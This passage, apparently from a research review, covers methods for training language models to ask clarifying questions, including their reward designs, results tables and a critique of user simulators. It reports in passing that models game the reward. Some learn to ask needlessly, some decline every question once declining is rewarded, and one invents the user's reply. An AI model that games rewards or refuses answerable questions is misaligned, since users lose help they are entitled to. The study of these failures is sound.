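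Here *P* is the probability that the fixed model assigns to the right answer, and the logarithms are natural. If a reply raises this probability from 20% to 60%, the gain is log(0.6 ÷ 0.2), or about 1.1. CIGAsk limits the gain to between −0.5 and 2 and multiplies it by 0.3, so this question would earn 0.33. The calculation is a counterfactual replay that keeps the agent's question and removes only the user's reply, so it measures how much the missing detail helps that model.

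Information gain can reward only questions that the model asks, so it does nothing for an attempt that asks none. A second reward teaches the model when to ask, using labels that mark each training request as ambiguous or clear:

| | Model asks | Model does not ask |
|---|---|---|
| **Ambiguous request** | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| **Clear request** | −0.3 | 0 |

The model also earns a score from 0 to 1 for how closely the words of its final answer match the correct answer. CIGAsk standardizes the information gain separately from the other two rewards and applies it only to the question that earned it, so a useless question in a successful attempt no longer gets the same credit as a useful one.

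Li and colleagues trained versions of Qwen2.5 with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, using five attempts per request and up to three questions per attempt. They had GPT-4o play the user, gave it the user's intended meaning, and instructed it to answer only the point raised, never reveal a figure, and push back on vague questions. Without those rules, the model being trained could have achieved a high information gain by asking the user for the answer.

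The main dataset, PACIFIC, contains questions about companies' financial tables, and 16% of the questions are ambiguous. One question is about an operating loss carryforward, but the table lists figures for both 2018 and 2019. An untrained model asked for "more context", got no new information and gave a wrong total. The trained model asked which period the user meant and then found the right figure.

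These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter model, with and without each reward:

| Rewards used in training | Answer score | Answer score when it asked | Asks if ambiguous | Asks if clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 0.581 | – | 0% | 0% |
| Answer score only | 0.683 | 0.657 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| Answer score and information gain | 0.736 | 0.733 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Answer score and bonus for when to ask | 0.744 | 0.700 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
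| All three | 0.795 | 0.768 | 87.3% | 26.0% |

Without the bonus, the model asked about few of the ambiguous requests. It also failed to ask properly about twice as often, for instance by writing a question and then inventing the user's reply. Without information gain, it still asked often, but its questions were less useful. When the model in training, rather than the fixed model, calculated its information gain, the answer score fell to 0.607 and the score after asking fell to 0.359.

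The model trained with the full method still asks many needless questions. If the test questions have the same mix of clear and ambiguous requests as the whole dataset, about 61% of the conversations in which the model asked something concerned clear requests, because clear requests are much more common. When the same method was applied to Gemma-2-9B instead, the model asked questions in response to about 81.3% of ambiguous requests and only 3.1% of clear ones, which lowers the needless share to about 17%.

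All the published scores come from single training runs, and the way they vary with bonus size suggests that chance affected them. With the bonus set at 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, the answer scores were 0.736, 0.702, 0.795 and 0.703. It is hard to see why a small bonus would be worse than none and a medium one much better than either. Differences between runs could easily explain the smaller gaps in the table, but the rise in asking about ambiguous requests, from 17.1% to 87.3%, is much too large for that explanation.

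### Asking for what the user can supply

A question can be about the right detail and still be useless because the user doesn't know the answer. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) accounted for this when they trained CLARITI, an 8-billion-parameter model that reads a vague bug report and writes questions for the user before a separate coding agent starts work.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues first removed different kinds of information from SWE-bench Verified tasks and measured how the coding agent's success changed. Using a version of the averaged split, they found that error details, such as an error message or a record of where the program crashed, were most closely associated with success. The order of the other categories is uncertain because the margins of error overlap. They also argue that users most often omit the expected behaviour, but the paper is inconsistent on this point.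 In the text, 65% of unclear reports lack the expected behaviour and 33% lack error details, while a table reverses the two figures.

They then compared questions that the full report could answer with questions it could not. A user can share a crash record or give a Python version, but is unlikely to know the order in which a program's internal components run. Answerable questions tended to be about something the user could see or do, and to cover one small thing at a time.

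CLARITI's training reward is the average of four scores:

reward = (non-redundancy + diversity + answerability + relevance) ÷ 4

The first score falls when a question asks for something the report already states. The second falls when questions repeat one another or would fit almost any bug report. The third is the share of questions that the full report can answer, and the fourth gives more weight to the kinds of information most associated with success. Training applies the scores in this order, and a set of questions that scores too low on any one of them gets no reward. This order prevents a model from getting credit for an answerable question that only asks about a stated fact.

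On 250 unclear reports, with answers taken from the full versions, the results were:

| Source of questions | Tasks solved | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Full report supplied | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI asked 41% fewer questions than GPT-5 and solved three more tasks, which is effectively a tie. Vijayvargiya and colleagues say that it reached 88% of the performance possible with the full report. But the coding agent solved 22.4% of the tasks without any help, so it is fairer to measure how much of the loss from missing information the questions recovered. CLARITI's questions recovered 14.4 of the 19.2 percentage points lost, or 75%, and GPT-5's recovered 69%.

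It is less clear that answerability explains the result. Removing the answerability part of the reward cut success to 24.4%, but the measured share of answerable questions fell only from 37.3% to 34.1%. Before reinforcement learning, CLARITI had a slightly higher share, 38.2%, but barely helped the coding agent, possibly because it asked only 1.5 questions per task. Even the finished model mostly asked questions that the full report could not answer or that the vague report had already answered.

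### Rewarding only what the questions recover

Neither CIGAsk's bonus nor CLARITI's checks are necessary if the reward measures directly how much of the missing information the agent obtained. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, tried this with requests for pictures. They broke detailed descriptions of photographs into separate facts, hid between 1 and 15 of them, and rewrote the rest as an ordinary request. The assistant, Qwen3-8B, questioned a simulated user and then wrote a description for an image generator. Its reward was

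recovered share = hidden details in the final description ÷ all hidden details

The agent gets no reward just for asking a question, and a vague question uses up a turn that could have revealed a detail. The agent attempted each request 32 times during training, and the group's average reward was subtracted from each attempt's reward without dividing by the spread of rewards.

When the assistant could ask one question per hidden detail, it recovered 27.7% of the details before training and 78.2% after. Pranav M R and colleagues also tested it without letting it ask, to check that it had not just become better at guessing. In that test it recovered 14.8% before training and 13.6% after, so the improvement came from its questions. This control separates asking from guessing more clearly than a pass rate could.

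Training fixed the number of questions in advance, so the assistant had no practice deciding when to stop. When it could decide for itself, it asked fewer questions than there were hidden details and recovered less. Practising with a simulated user who might lose patience prepared it no better for impatient users than practising with a patient one.

Pranav M R and colleagues then tested the assistant on 76 people over 456 rounds. Each person looked at a photograph, described it, and answered questions for as long as they liked before the system generated a picture. With the trained assistant, people answered an average of 2.8 questions, compared with 4.9 with the untrained one, and finished about a minute and a half sooner. Answering questions raised the picture's similarity to the photograph by 0.0160 with the trained assistant and 0.0085 with the untrained one. The trained assistant's questions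 were about 21 words longer and got longer answers, so people read and wrote more overall, despite answering fewer questions.

This is better evidence than most clarification research offers, since the people wrote their own requests and could stop whenever they wanted. But they could look at the photograph throughout, so they could always answer questions about it. Someone who asks for a logo or a retry module often has no such reference and can't answer every question about what they want. The similarity score also does not measure whether people liked the pictures more.

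### Asking for the sake of the reward

A reward for asking can teach a model to ask whether or not it needs the answer. *KARL* (2026) describes the same problem in training models to decline questions they can't answer. The models stopped declining when only right answers earned a reward, but often ended up declining every question when declining earned a fixed reward. All the attempts in a group then earned the same reward, so GRPO had no differences to learn from and the model kept declining.

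CIGAsk's smaller model shows a milder version of this problem. When Li and colleagues trained it with the bonus but without information gain, it asked about as often as the full version, but its answers after asking scored close to zero because it hadn't learned to use the replies. The penalty for asking about clear requests discourages a model from asking about every request, and testing on a mix of clear and ambiguous requests shows whether the penalty works. Trinh and colleagues did not run such a test on the model they trained with HiL-Bench.

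Another protection is to train the decision to ask separately from the wording, as BACE does. *Clarify or Answer* (Cao, Wen and Wang, 2026) does this for questions about pictures, such as whether a photo was taken in the first or second half of the year, where the answer may depend on the country. One component learns from labelled examples whether to ask. Some examples add the missing fact to the question and others add an irrelevant one, so the component can't treat every longer question as clear. GRPO trains only the component that writes the clarifying question, so that component can't increase its reward by asking more often. However, its reward includes 0.5 points whenever the user's reply changes the final answer, even if the answer changes from right to wrong. CIGAsk avoids this by checking whether the reply made the right answer more likely.

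### When the user and the right answer are simulated too

All of these training methods use a simulated user, and the model may learn habits that suit only that user. In CIGAsk, replacing GPT-4o with a small model as the simulated user lowered the answer score from 0.795 to 0.677. The small model's reply matched the user's intended meaning in only one of eight cases checked, so a good question could go unrewarded. Such errors are easy to find, but a simulated user who is more helpful than real people is harder to notice. According to *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), simulated users are more polite than real customers and give more specific information, which creates an "easy mode" for agents.

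In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one assistant with different simulated users and compared them in a study with 283 people. The copy trained with a language model told to act like a user kept improving during training, but people preferred it to the untrained assistant only 51% of the time. The copy trained with a simulator fitted to messages from real users won 58% of its comparisons. In a separate automatic test, the choice of simulator made no significant difference to performance in coding or maths, where most tasks have a correct answer.

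The picture assistant also learned from a language model told to act like a user, yet it helped real people. Its reward may explain the difference. Suh and colleagues had language models rate whole conversations, and an assistant can earn a high rating in many ways, whereas the picture assistant had to obtain particular facts to earn its reward. A strict reward may make up for an unrealistic simulated user, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

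A strict reward depends on a correct and complete answer key. If the key required an arbitrary format, CIGAsk would reward a question that revealed that format, just as SWE-Gym's tests reward a lucky guess. When the user has not yet decided what they want, there is no answer key.

The rewards also barely measure whether the agent should have asked the user. CLARITI loses credit for asking about something in the bug report, but not for asking about something in the project's code or records. In the checkout example, asking the shop's owner whether timed-out payments had gone through would earn credit if the full version of the request mentioned it, even though the agent could have read the answer in the logs. A better training task would place some of the missing details in the project and leave others known only to the user, then penalize the agent more for asking about the first kind than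 for looking them up.
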